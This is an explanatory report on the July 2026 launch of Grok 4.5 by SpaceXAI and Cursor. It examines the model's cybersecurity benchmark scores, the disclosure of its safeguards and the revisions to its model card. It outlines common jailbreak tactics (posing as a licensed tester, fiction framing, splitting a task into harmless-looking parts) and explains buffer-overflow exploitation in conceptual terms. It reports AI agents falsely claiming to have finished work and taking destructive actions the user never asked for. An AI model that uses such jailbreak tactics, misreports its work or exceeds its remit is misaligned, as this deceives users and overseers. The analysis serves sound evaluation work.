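# Grok 4.5: cybersecurity capabilities and safety disclosures at launch

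## Grok 4.5, its makers and the terms of cyber safety testing

Grok 4.5 is a large language model that SpaceXAI and Cursor released on 8 July 2026. SpaceXAI is the artificial intelligence business of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Cursor makes an AI code editor. They trained the model together and sell it mainly for programming and for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task of many steps by itself, running commands and checking the results. A model that can do this with ordinary code can also look for security flaws in code. On launch day, the companies addressed this publicly only in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which had one sentence about new safeguards. A model card with test results came the following week.

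### The two companies

SpaceXAI used to be xAI, which made the earlier Grok models. SpaceX merged with xAI earlier in 2026, and the business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026). The legal entity is still XAI LLC, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI, 2026) uses both names for the company.

SpaceX and Cursor were still separate companies when they launched Grok 4.5, and each published its own post. SpaceXAI released the model card later. In June, SpaceX had signed a binding, all-stock deal to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, at a value of $60 billion, as Dina reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026). The deal closed on 14 August, and Cursor (2026) announced the closing that day. Axios' launch-day story, *Scoop* (2026), treated the purchase as complete about five weeks before it closed.

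The names have kept changing since. In October Musk said the AI unit would become SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). At the end of November the Cursor editor became "Grok Build", as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). In July that name had referred only to SpaceXAI's own coding agent, a program that takes instructions in a terminal window and edits code. Grok 4.6 followed Grok 4.5 on 12 August, and Cursor has since released Grok 4.7.

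### Training

Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network that contains many sub-networks called experts. A routing component sends each token (a word or part of one) to only a few experts, so the model uses less computation than its size would suggest.

SpaceXAI pretrained a new base model on public data, data it had generated and data it had secured the rights to, with a cutoff of January 2026. Training then continued on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to Cursor's user forum post *Grok 4.5 is now available!* This data records what developers and their AI agents do in a codebase and how they use their tools in the editor. In a footnote to the model card, SpaceXAI calls this stage "supplemental training" on anonymized workflow data.

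The companies also used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of such tasks, centred on multi-step software engineering, and notes that single attempts can run for many hours. Cursor wanted many of the problems to be too hard for the best existing models. Its engineers specified problems and ways to verify the solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built the practice environments.

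Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, Cursor's own coding test. Cursor disclosed this and left CursorBench out of its launch results. The same problem could affect any test that draws on public software, including tests on published security flaws.

### Price and distribution

Grok 4.5 launched at a list price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Cursor also offered a faster variant at $4 and $18. Osmani wrote in a field note on the model that the standard price applies only below 200,000 tokens of context, and that the rates double above that. Axios compared the price with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model Musk compared Grok 4.5 to, and $1 and $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model.

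Price has some bearing on security because searching a program for flaws takes many attempts, most of which fail. A lower price helps both attackers and defenders. An agent that reads two million tokens of code and logs over a long session, and writes 100,000, would cost $4.60 at Grok 4.5's standard rate and $12.50 at Opus 4.8's. The actual ratio could be larger or smaller, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job.

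SpaceXAI sold the model through its API, which lets other companies' software use it, and made it the default in Grok Build and in its add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Cursor offered it on every plan, and developers could also reach it through gateways such as OpenRouter and Cloudflare. GitHub (2026) began adding it to its Copilot coding assistant on 28 July. The consumer Grok apps and the social network X were to get it later.

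Grok 4.5 was not available in the European Union at first. SpaceXAI expected to open access there in mid-July, and its launch post gave no reason for the delay. In a forum post, Cursor promised EU access in "the coming weeks", and it later added a line saying the model was available everywhere.

### From fixing bugs to finding vulnerabilities

Neither launch post lists security work among the training material, so if Grok 4.5 is good at security tasks, much of that skill presumably came from its training in programming. The sample request that SpaceXAI printed for new API customers asks the model to find and fix a bug in a one-line function that computes a median. That bug only produces wrong answers, but some bugs are security vulnerabilities.

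Suppose a small program prints name badges. It copies a name from a file into a slot in memory with room for 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to check the length. Nobody notices for years because no visitor has a name too long for the slot. Then somebody gives the program a file with 5,000 letters. The copy runs past the end of the slot and overwrites the data stored next to it, and the program crashes.

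The missing check is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not want. The file of 5,000 letters is a **proof of concept**, an input or short program that shows the flaw is real by triggering it. An **exploit** puts the flaw to use. For example, the program may store the address of the instruction it will run next close to the slot. An attacker who works out exactly where can write a "name" whose last few characters replace that address, so that the badge printer runs code the attacker chose. The **patch** is the repair, here a line or two of code that rejects any name too long for the slot.

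Getting from the crash to the exploit can be a lot of work. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory and plant guard values that reveal an overwrite, and an attacker has to defeat both. Plenty of crashes never lead anywhere. This matters for reading test scores, since a model that can reliably produce the file of 5,000 letters may or may not be able to take over the printer. (CyberGym, the public benchmark that SpaceXAI used, has an agent reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software.)

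Suppose an engineer receives a complaint that the badge printer sometimes crashes. The engineer reads the code, follows the name from the file to the slot, guesses that long names cause the crash, and runs the program with one to check. An attacker with the same source code takes the same steps in the same order. Their work differs only afterwards, when the engineer writes a patch and the attacker writes an exploit. Even the patch can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to see where the check was added, then target everyone who has not updated.

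Cursor writes that the practice environments used in training teach Grok 4.5 to "investigate problems, use tools, recover from mistakes, and verify results", which are also useful skills in security work. Two of the coding tests in SpaceXAI's model card are closer to security work. ProgramBench requires an agent to rebuild a program's behaviour from the compiled file and its documentation, without the source code, which resembles reverse engineering. Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks include what SpaceXAI calls "security-style workflows".

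OpenAI had seen the same overlap earlier. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* says the model was trained on ordinary software engineering tasks, such as code review and frontend work, and judges it "very capable in the cybersecurity domain", though below OpenAI's threshold for High capability. This suggests that training on ordinary coding can produce cybersecurity skill, but it doesn't prove it, since the tasks listed are only examples and don't rule out security training. A real attack also requires more than skill with code, because an intruder has to choose a target, move from one machine to the next and avoid notice.

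### Dual use, safeguards and jailbreaks

A **dual-use** request serves a defender and an attacker equally well. For example, someone might paste in the badge printer's source code and ask for an input that crashes it. The program's maintainer would ask for this, and so would a burglar who wants to print a badge, so the model can't tell from the wording which of them is asking. Other requests are easier to judge, such as a request for the patch, which is benign, or a request for help breaking into a named hospital's payroll server and locking its files, which is harmful.

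The company describes abilities as well as requests as dual-use. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI's published policy on severe risks, gives offensive cybersecurity as an example of a dual-use capability. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI argues that defenders have the most to gain from the model's skill, since it helps more with finding and repairing flaws than with running an attack from start to finish. This argument is weakened by the fact that attackers also need to find flaws, as in the badge printer example.

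**Safeguards** are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model itself to recognise and decline certain requests, and such a reply is called a **refusal**. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that inspects a user's message before the model answers. In its card, OpenAI similarly distinguishes between the model and the product, and counts limits on an agent's network access among the product's protections.

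Safeguards can fail by helping an attacker or by refusing to help a maintainer fix a vulnerable printer. SpaceXAI is open about wanting to avoid the second failure. It describes its safeguards as "high-precision and non-intrusive" and writes that it does not restrict any legitimate use. A developer cannot avoid both failures on dual-use requests unless it knows something about the user beyond the words of the request.

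A **jailbreak** is a way of wording or arranging a request to get past a model's safeguards. An attacker might claim to be a licensed tester, present the attack as a scene in a novel, or split the task into a dozen small questions that each look harmless. Jailbreaks can also appear in the system message, the standing instructions that a business gives the model before any user starts a conversation.

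### What a model card is for

A **model card**, or system card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, test results, risks and safeguards. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as an industry-standard safety report. Outsiders cannot run most of a developer's internal tests, so for many questions the card is their only evidence.

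Developers write system cards for different purposes. OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card as an outline of safety measures. Similarly, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April by the company that is now SpaceXAI, opens as an assessment of the model's "safety profile". The stated "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card, published three months later, is to set out the model's strengths and limitations and "to inform where this model is most useful", which makes it closer to a buyer's guide. The card does report on safeguards, but cybersecurity takes up two of the revised version's 28 pages, after long sections on coding, engineering and office work.

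### Three questions about a model's cyber risk

SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 card reports ability and safeguard behaviour as separate numbers. The company's earlier Grok 4.20 card similarly separated malicious use from dual-use capability. This separation is sound, but it needs to distinguish three questions rather than two, because a reassuring answer to one does not imply a reassuring answer to the others.

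Testers switch off the model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. Refusals would otherwise hide its ability, since a model that declines every task scores zero however skilled it is. Ordinary customers never use the model in this state, but the resulting unrestricted score gives a rough idea of what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. The score is only a rough guide because better tools or more attempts can raise it.

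Two rates measure how a model with its safeguards on responds to people who simply ask for help. The harmful compliance rate is the share of requests the model should refuse but carries out, and the benign refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would have a perfect score on harmful compliance but be useless. Dual-use requests make these rates less reliable, because the tester must first decide whether the model should refuse a request like the badge-printer one. That decision determines whether a helpful answer or a refusal counts as a failure, so the tester can change both rates without any change in the model.

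To test how hard the safeguards are to get past, the tester keeps trying after the model refuses. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred attempts on average and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a script can make that many attempts with little effort. Real attempts are not independent, because some wordings will never work, while one that does can often be reused for other requests and by other people. A low average success rate over a fixed list of known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how well the safeguards would resist an attacker who has time to invent a new one.

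## What SpaceXAI and Cursor announced, and when the model card appeared

On 8 July 2026, neither company published figures on what Grok 4.5 could do with its safeguards off, how it answered ordinary security requests, or how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks. Cursor's launch post had one sentence about safeguards, and SpaceXAI's had none. The first figures appeared in the model card of 14 July, which SpaceXAI revised on 20 July.

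### Launch day

Cursor wrote, "We've also added new safeguards reflecting the model's cybersecurity capabilities." The sentence ended a short paragraph about subscription plans, right after an offer of double usage for the first week. A reader could infer that Cursor thought the model skilled enough at security work to need extra safeguards. Cursor did not say how skilled it was, what the safeguards blocked, whether anyone had tested them, or where they were implemented. If they were part of Cursor's editor, customers using the model through SpaceXAI's API would not have had them.

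SpaceXAI's launch post did not mention cybersecurity, safeguards or a model card. It gave results from coding tests, a speed of 80 tokens per second, and a first-place result on a legal benchmark from Harvey, a maker of legal AI. It also reported that Grok 4.5 used an average of 15,954 output tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software projects, compared with 67,020 for Opus 4.8. Musk similarly pitched Grok 4.5 as a faster and cheaper "Opus-class model," Axios reported.

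Cursor also added a page on Grok 4.5 to its documentation that day. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to that documentation, lists the page's subjects as tools, strengths, EU availability and pricing. Safeguards are not on the list, but the log entry is only a summary and the page may have covered more.

A fuller statement from Cursor circulated on launch day. The Chinese news portal Sina republished a story from the Chinese outlet NetEase that attributes further remarks to Cursor's blog post. According to Sina's *SpaceX发力大模型竞争！联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5，进军金融、法律等企业级AI市场* (2026), Cursor had taken steps to identify and block malicious users, and wanted to protect legitimate security work, including finding and patching vulnerabilities, while limiting the uses most likely to cause harm. The timestamp is 3:37 a.m. on 9 July in China, which was still 8 July in the United States.

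Cursor's post did not contain these remarks on 29 July. Cursor may have cut them, or they may have come from a note or linked page outside the main text. Unlike the single sentence, they amount to a policy of letting defenders work and stopping attackers. Cursor did not explain how it would tell the two apart, which can't be done from the wording alone for a dual-use request like the one about the badge printer. The remarks also contain no test result.

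### What Cursor disclosed about CursorBench

Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the launch post that Grok 4.5's training data included a snapshot of Cursor's own codebase. A model that has seen the code behind a test can score well partly from memory, so its score can overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar code.

In the footnote, Cursor named the test and gave the direction of the error, but said it did not know the size. It had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark. Grok 4.5 had already trained on the snapshot, so the removal does not affect it. In another footnote, Cursor explained which rival scores came from the rivals' own reports and which one it had measured itself.

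This disclosure did Cursor little harm, since it had left CursorBench out of the published results anyway. Still, it shows that the launch post had room for a specific limitation. A similar note on cybersecurity might have included one test, its score, and how the safeguards affected that score. Neither version of the model card mentions the CursorBench problem, so a customer who read only the card would not have learned of it.

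### How the press retold it

Bloomberg also covered the launch. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026), a summary published in the magazine Canadian Lawyer on 9 July, cites Bloomberg's observation that Musk was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI while seeking clients on Wall Street. The Sina story makes both points too, so it probably also drew on Bloomberg, which may be where it got the fuller Cursor statement.

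So cited Cursor's blog post but reversed its meaning on cybersecurity. So wrote that Cursor had built in safeguards "to enhance" the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Cursor had written that the safeguards reflected those capabilities, meaning that the model had become good enough at security work for the company to put limits on it. "Reflecting" is vague and the mistake is easy to make, but it could have led a law firm reading the magazine to think that Grok 4.5 offered better protection for client files.

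Two other outlets made similar mistakes. The Sina story opens by describing new cybersecurity functions in the model, though it describes the safeguards accurately a few lines later. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceXAI Challenges OpenAI and Anthropic With Enterprise-Focused Grok 4.5* lists cybersecurity with law and finance among the kinds of work the model was expanding into. Neither company had presented security as a product area in its launch post. Reporters had only one unexplained sentence to work from, and these three outlets guessed that it described a feature.

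### Early criticism

Park (2026) complained most bluntly about the missing documents, in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* on the news site Forkast. The byline describes Park as a "Forkast mind", and the site advertises "12 minds reporting", so an AI system may have written the article. Its claims can still be checked, and some are better supported than others.

Park wrote that SpaceXAI had released the model without a model card, system card or safety benchmarks, which was true until 14 July. Park also argued that Cursor's safeguards could not replace an account from SpaceXAI of how the model behaves when it works by itself. That argument was reasonable when the only public information was one sentence from Cursor.

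Another claim, that no independent evaluation existed, was wrong. SpaceXAI's launch charts already included a result on DeepSWE 1.1, a software-repair benchmark, which its maker, Datacurve, had run with a neutral harness (the software that lets a model act as an agent). Grok 4.5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 scored 59%. On the older DeepSWE 1.0, with each developer's own harness, Grok 4.5 led by 62% to about 56%. The benchmark version changed along with the harness, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Within days, Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also published rankings that placed the model fourth on its general index. These evaluations covered coding and general ability, so they did not answer the complaint about safety.

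Park's comparison with OpenAI has held up better. According to Park, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 documents the model claiming work it had not done, taking destructive actions on things the user never named, and going beyond what the user intended. SpaceXAI's card covers the first of these with an internal test called FalseClaimBench, which compares what an agent reports having done with the actual state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84%. Neither version of the card has a test for the other two behaviours, although SpaceXAI writes in the introduction that the model works autonomously "while keeping its user in control". Destructive actions by an agent that can run commands on a company's machines are a security matter even when no attacker is involved.

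The software engineer Addy Osmani was much friendlier in *Notes on Grok 4.5*. Osmani admired the engineering and never claimed that a card was missing, but asked SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and governance. For the time being, Osmani recommended the model for "fast, cost-sensitive, lower-stakes work". The card partly met the request on safeguards, but it has nothing on governance, such as who at the company decides that a model is safe to release. Osmani also mentioned concerns about harmful content from Grok and attention from regulators. The card's refusal figures relate only to the harmful content.

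### The card of 14 July

SpaceXAI dated the first version of the model card 14 July, six days after the launch. Cursor announced it the same day in an 18-word blog post, according to Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), an index of company blogs. The 22-page card covers coding, office work, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, jailbreaks, general refusals, mental health, and behaviours such as flattery and political bias.

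It had the first published figures on all three aspects of cyber risk. SpaceXAI reported an unrestricted score on CyberGym, refusal rates on an internal set of cyber tasks called HackerBench, and the share of forbidden requests that the model carried out under jailbreak attack. (The jailbreak figure covers forbidden requests in general, with no separate number for cyber.)

Although the delay was only six days, many people must have tried the model in real codebases before they could read anything about its safety tests. Cursor was doubling customers' usage allowance for the first week, and SpaceXAI was offering free use for a limited time in Grok Build and Cursor. The companies also launched the model while the US government was tightening its scrutiny of new AI models, as the story on Sina noted. That scrutiny does not by itself mean that any law required the card sooner.

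SpaceXAI may have published the model card late because it had the safety results on 8 July but needed a few more days to write them up. Or it may have finished the tests after the release, which would be worse, because it would have sold the model before knowing how its safeguards performed. SpaceXAI gives no dates for its tests. It says that, unless stated otherwise, the results come from the "final deployed checkpoint", the version that customers use, but it could have tested that version before or after the release.

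### The revision of 20 July

The revised card still has 14 July on its cover, with the revision date underneath. SpaceXAI included no list of changes, so readers have to compare the two files to find them.

Most of the six extra pages are about engineering. SpaceXAI added FrontierSWE, a set of coding problems that each have a 20-hour limit, and Grok 4.5 came second on it to Anthropic's Fable 5. A new section covers circuit design, 3D modelling and computer-aided design. The company also added many results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which had appeared in only one chart of the first version. Some of these additions lowered Grok 4.5's ranking, from first to second (behind GPT-5.6 Sol) on a test of banking workflows and from fourth to fifth on a test of professional office tasks.

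Other changes look like corrections. On DeepSWE 1.1, the first card listed a score of 44% for Grok 4.3, SpaceXAI's previous model. The launch post had listed that score for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, and the revised card does the same. On APEX-SWE, another coding test, the revision lowered Fable 5's score from 65.5% to 54.8%, which cut its lead over Grok 4.5 from about 14 points to under 4. The revised card attributes the APEX-SWE results to Mercor, the company that runs the test, so the new figure is probably correct.

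The revision also removes GPT-5.5's result on FalseClaimBench, and SpaceXAI gives no reason. In the first version, GPT-5.5 scored 65%, the closest result to Grok 4.5's 84%. The closest is now Opus 4.8 at 59%, which makes Grok 4.5's lead look larger. SpaceXAI reworded its description of the scoring at the same time, so it may have dropped a result that no longer fitted the definition.

The revision also almost certainly introduced a copying error. The revised card lists the same results for Grok 4.5 on DeepSearchQA and RelBench, and does the same for Opus 4.8, although the two benchmarks have little in common. DeepSearchQA tests whether a model can answer questions that take several steps of searching, while RelBench tests predictions from databases with many linked tables.

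| Test | Model | 14 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | Grok 4.5 | 85.3% | 38.4% |
| DeepSearchQA | Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| DeepSearchQA | GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | not listed |
| RelBench | Grok 4.5 | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| RelBench | Opus 4.8 | 40.7% | 40.7% |

A new footnote says that SpaceXAI ran DeepSearchQA on an internal implementation. A different implementation could change the scores, but it is very unlikely to reproduce both RelBench figures to the decimal. If each new score could fall anywhere in a 20-point range, the chance of both matching would be about 1 in 40,000. The mistake is very likely accidental, because it hurts SpaceXAI by taking 47 points off Grok 4.5's score and putting Opus 4.8 ahead. The 14 July figures are the ones to use.

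A change in the biology section matters more for how far to trust the card on safety. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. In the first version, SpaceXAI wrote that it had scored WMDP with the release safeguards in place. In the revision, it removed that description and wrote that the biology and chemistry tests ran without any safeguards unless otherwise stated. The scores are the same in both versions, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry. Both set-ups could produce the same scores if the safeguards never triggered on multiple-choice questions. It is more likely that one of the descriptions was wrong, and readers need to know which one to tell whether the scores were measured without safeguards.

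Apart from DeepSearchQA, the only numerical score for Grok 4.5 that changed was for office tasks, by four points out of more than 1,500. Nearly all the other edits were to rivals' scores, labels and descriptions, so the card's comparisons deserve more caution than its figures for Grok 4.5, and anyone quoting the comparisons should say which version of the card they used. On the cyber pages, too, SpaceXAI replaced the CyberGym comparison with other models and reworded its account of HackerBench, but left Grok 4.5's results on both unchanged.

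## The capability test: reproducing known vulnerabilities

SpaceXAI measured Grok 4.5's hacking ability with one public benchmark, CyberGym. With its safeguards off, the model reproduced 80.4% of the known vulnerabilities in the test. That score ranked first among the three models in the 14 July card and third among the six in the 20 July revision.

### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. For each one, it keeps the input that caused the crash and later checks whether the developers' repair works. A test-maker therefore has the flawed program, the repaired program and an input that crashes only the flawed one.

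Many memory errors do no visible damage. If somebody gives the badge printer a 65-letter name, one letter too long, the extra letter may overwrite data the program isn't using, and the program keeps running. CyberGym therefore compiles its programs with sanitizers, extra checks that print an error report and crash the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't, as it would with the 65th letter.

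To build each task, the researchers found the exact code change that fixed the flaw and had GPT-4.1 turn the developer's note on that change into a short description. They excluded flaws whose notes were too vague or covered several fixes at once. This left 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, including widely used ones such as OpenSSL, FFmpeg and cURL. All of the vulnerabilities became public between January 2017 and April 2025.

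In the main version of the test, the agent receives the unrepaired source code, a description of the flaw, and a copy of the program to run. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and give the flaw's type, cause and rough location. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. The agent has to produce a proof of concept. It can submit one, see what the program does, and try again.

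In one example from the paper, GPT-4.1 had to reproduce a flaw in an image library. The description named the faulty function and said that one block of the image file had to be shorter than five bytes. The agent found the function in the code and a sample image among the project's test files, then used both to build a malformed image. This image had no effect at first, but the program crashed after the agent added a single empty byte.

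CyberGym grades an answer by running the submitted file on the flawed and repaired versions of the program. To pass, the file must trigger the sanitizer in the flawed version but not in the repaired one. A file that crashes both fails because it has probably hit some other bug. Among 759 crashes in supposedly repaired programs, the researchers found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete repairs.

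The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, and Level 1 is the main version. At Level 0 the agent gets the code without the description, and Levels 2 and 3 add further help, up to the repair itself. SpaceXAI doesn't state which level it used. It was almost certainly Level 1, because the card refers to "known vulnerabilities" and because most of the industry reports that level, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst.

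Level 1 was hard until recently. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. The best result in their own tests was 22.0%, from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to depthfirst, so by July a score of 80.4% was strong but no longer exceptional.

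### A crash is not an exploit

SpaceXAI describes CyberGym as testing whether an agent can reproduce crashes and assemble "working exploits for known vulnerabilities". The part about exploits is wrong. CyberGym gives full marks for an input that crashes the vulnerable program and does not require the agent to take control of it. In the CyberGym paper, Wang and colleagues list exploitation and patching as future work. SpaceXAI kept the wording in its July revision and in the Grok 4.6 model card.

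CyberGym's test ends when the agent triggers a crash, but a newer benchmark, ExploitBench, also scores the steps that follow. As Epoch AI describes it, ExploitBench measures how far an agent gets through a series of steps: reaching the vulnerable code, triggering a crash, building reliable ways to read and write the program's memory, and finally running code of the agent's choosing. The usual protections, such as randomized memory addresses, stay on.

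OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym but 25.95% on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn vulnerabilities into working exploits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. The two tests use different tasks, so the gap only roughly indicates how many crashes become exploits. A security team that took SpaceXAI's description literally would think Grok 4.5 can write exploits for four in five known flaws, and nothing in the card supports that.

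Better tests were available by July. Anthropic wrote that when it released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model, but that ExploitBench and ExploitGym had since filled that gap. SpaceXAI used neither benchmark for Grok 4.5.

### From first place to third

SpaceXAI has now published three sets of CyberGym scores that include Grok 4.5. The latest is in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

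| Model | Card of 14 July | Revision of 20 July | Grok 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | not listed | 83.8% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not listed | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | not listed | 73.1% | not listed |

SpaceXAI explained in a footnote that Opus 4.8 scored zero because Anthropic's models had refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI was honest about the refusals, but a zero for refusing did not belong in a chart of ability. Because SpaceXAI had switched off Grok 4.5's safeguards, the chart compared Grok 4.5's skill with Opus 4.8's refusals. Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1% when SpaceXAI used a figure that refusals had not distorted.

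A zero of this kind indicates what an ordinary customer would get from Opus 4.8 by asking for the same thing. For that purpose, the fair comparison is with Grok 4.5 as customers use it, with safeguards on, but SpaceXAI has not published that CyberGym score.

Refusals also distort some independent rankings. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching flaws, counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 55.36% on it, while a second entry for the same model, marked "CVP", scores 74.58%. The label presumably refers to a programme that gives security professionals access with fewer restrictions. A model can also score below its ability without refusing. In tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to request confirmation from the user, received no reply, and scored under 3%.

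For the revision, SpaceXAI said it took rivals' scores from their developers' system cards, using results without safeguards "where available". This improved the comparison and moved Grok 4.5 out of first place. Refusals may still have lowered some of the scores, since results without safeguards may not have been available for every model.

GPT-5.5's score is the most doubtful. Both July cards list 73.7%, but OpenAI reported 81.8% in its own comparison in June, and SpaceXAI later used that figure in the Grok 4.6 card. SpaceXAI may have run GPT-5.5 itself for the first card and got a score eight points lower because of refusals or a weaker set-up, then kept that number when it rewrote the rest. If the July chart had used 81.8%, Grok 4.5 would have come fourth.

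In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI also lowered Grok 4.5's score from 80.4% to 79.0%, without giving a reason next to the chart. A fresh run could easily produce a change of that size, but it affects the comparison with Grok 4.6, whose score of 79.7% is slightly above the restated figure and slightly below the original.

### How much a lead of two points is worth

Suppose SpaceXAI ran each of the 1,507 tasks once. If we treat the tasks as a sample of all the similar flaws that could have been in the test, the standard error of Grok 4.5's 80.4% score is √(0.804 × 0.196 / 1,507), or about 1.0 percentage point. Opus 4.8's score has a similar error, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. Grok 4.5's lead of 2.3 points is therefore only about one and a half standard errors. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much roughly one time in eight.

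SpaceXAI doesn't say how many tasks it ran. Wang and colleagues offer a cheaper subset of 300 tasks, on which the standard error for a single score would be about 2.3 points, as large as the lead. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because if both models faced the same tasks, some of the chance variation would cancel out and the comparison would be more precise than one based on separate samples. Estimating how much more precise would require the results for each task, which SpaceXAI hasn't published.

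The bigger problem is that companies ran the tests differently. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% just by letting it reason for longer. They also ran GPT-4.1 in four agent programs, which solved similar shares of the tasks but often different tasks. Counting every task that at least one program solved gave a score of 18.4%, nearly double the best single result. A company can therefore raise the same model's score by many points by allowing more attempts or longer reasoning. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on a way of building agents, also attributes its agent's CyberGym performance to architecture rather than to instructions about security.

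Web access can also affect the results, because the vulnerabilities are public and an agent that can search online may find a discussion of the flaw or of the benchmark itself. The NVIDIA team ruled this out in its tests. SpaceXAI does not say whether Grok 4.5 could go online.

Even without web access, the model may remember some answers. CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from April 2025 and Grok 4.5's training data runs to January 2026, so every flaw in the test was public before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues compared models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's cutoff, and found no significant difference for four models. That is mildly reassuring, but those models solved at most about 12% of the tasks, and the same check is impossible for Grok 4.5 because no tasks fall after its cutoff. Memorised answers have turned up elsewhere in security testing. *A Survey of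 LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison that identified 71 cases in which agents recalled the solution to a hacking puzzle from training instead of working it out.

High scores are also less meaningful than they seem. depthfirst found that some failures came from mismatches between the description, the patch and the expected crash, so the highest achievable score in practice is below 100%. Several companies now report more than 90%. depthfirst sells security products and has its own internal benchmark, but the arithmetic above supports its advice not to read much into small gaps.

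The scores place Grok 4.5 in the same group as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at reproducing known memory errors, but they don't establish an order within the group. They also don't cover other kinds of flaws, such as faulty login checks or weak encryption, because CyberGym relies on sanitizers, which limits it mainly to programs written in C and C++.

### Does the ability mainly help defenders?

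In every version of the card, SpaceXAI writes that the capability is "most useful to defenders", for finding and fixing vulnerabilities rather than for end-to-end attacks. At the level SpaceXAI almost certainly used, CyberGym tests none of these. The agent is given a description of the flaw, and it doesn't write a patch or break into anything.

Finding a flaw is much harder than reproducing one. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of CyberGym's tasks with a description of the flaw and 3.5% without it. The Berkeley group has since built a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), in which the agent must discover the flaw, prove it and patch it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports a 7.6% success rate on the full task, compared with 82.3% when the agent only had to write the patch, and concludes that discovery is the main bottleneck.

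There is some evidence that models better at reproducing known flaws are also better at finding new ones. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 current projects without vulnerability descriptions. GPT-5, which was better at reproduction, found 22 new flaws, while GPT-4.1 found seven. The researchers conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real ability. Two models are a small sample for that conclusion, but it would be surprising if a model that scores 80% at reproduction were useless at discovery. Still, we can't work out from that score how good it is at discovery.

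The July card has only indirect evidence of how well Grok 4.5 fixes vulnerabilities. The model does well on tests of repairing ordinary bugs, and many security patches are only a few lines long. The Grok 4.6 card later reported Grok 4.5's score on SecureCodeReview, an internal test of whether an agent can fix the security problems in a codebase without adding new ones. This is the only defensive test SpaceXAI has published for the model. Grok 4.5 scored 49.4%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 57.5% and GPT-5.5 at 64.1%, although it had roughly matched both at crashing programs. The Grok 4.6 card also gives Grok 4.5 a score of 35.2% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, an offensive skill that the July card did not measure.

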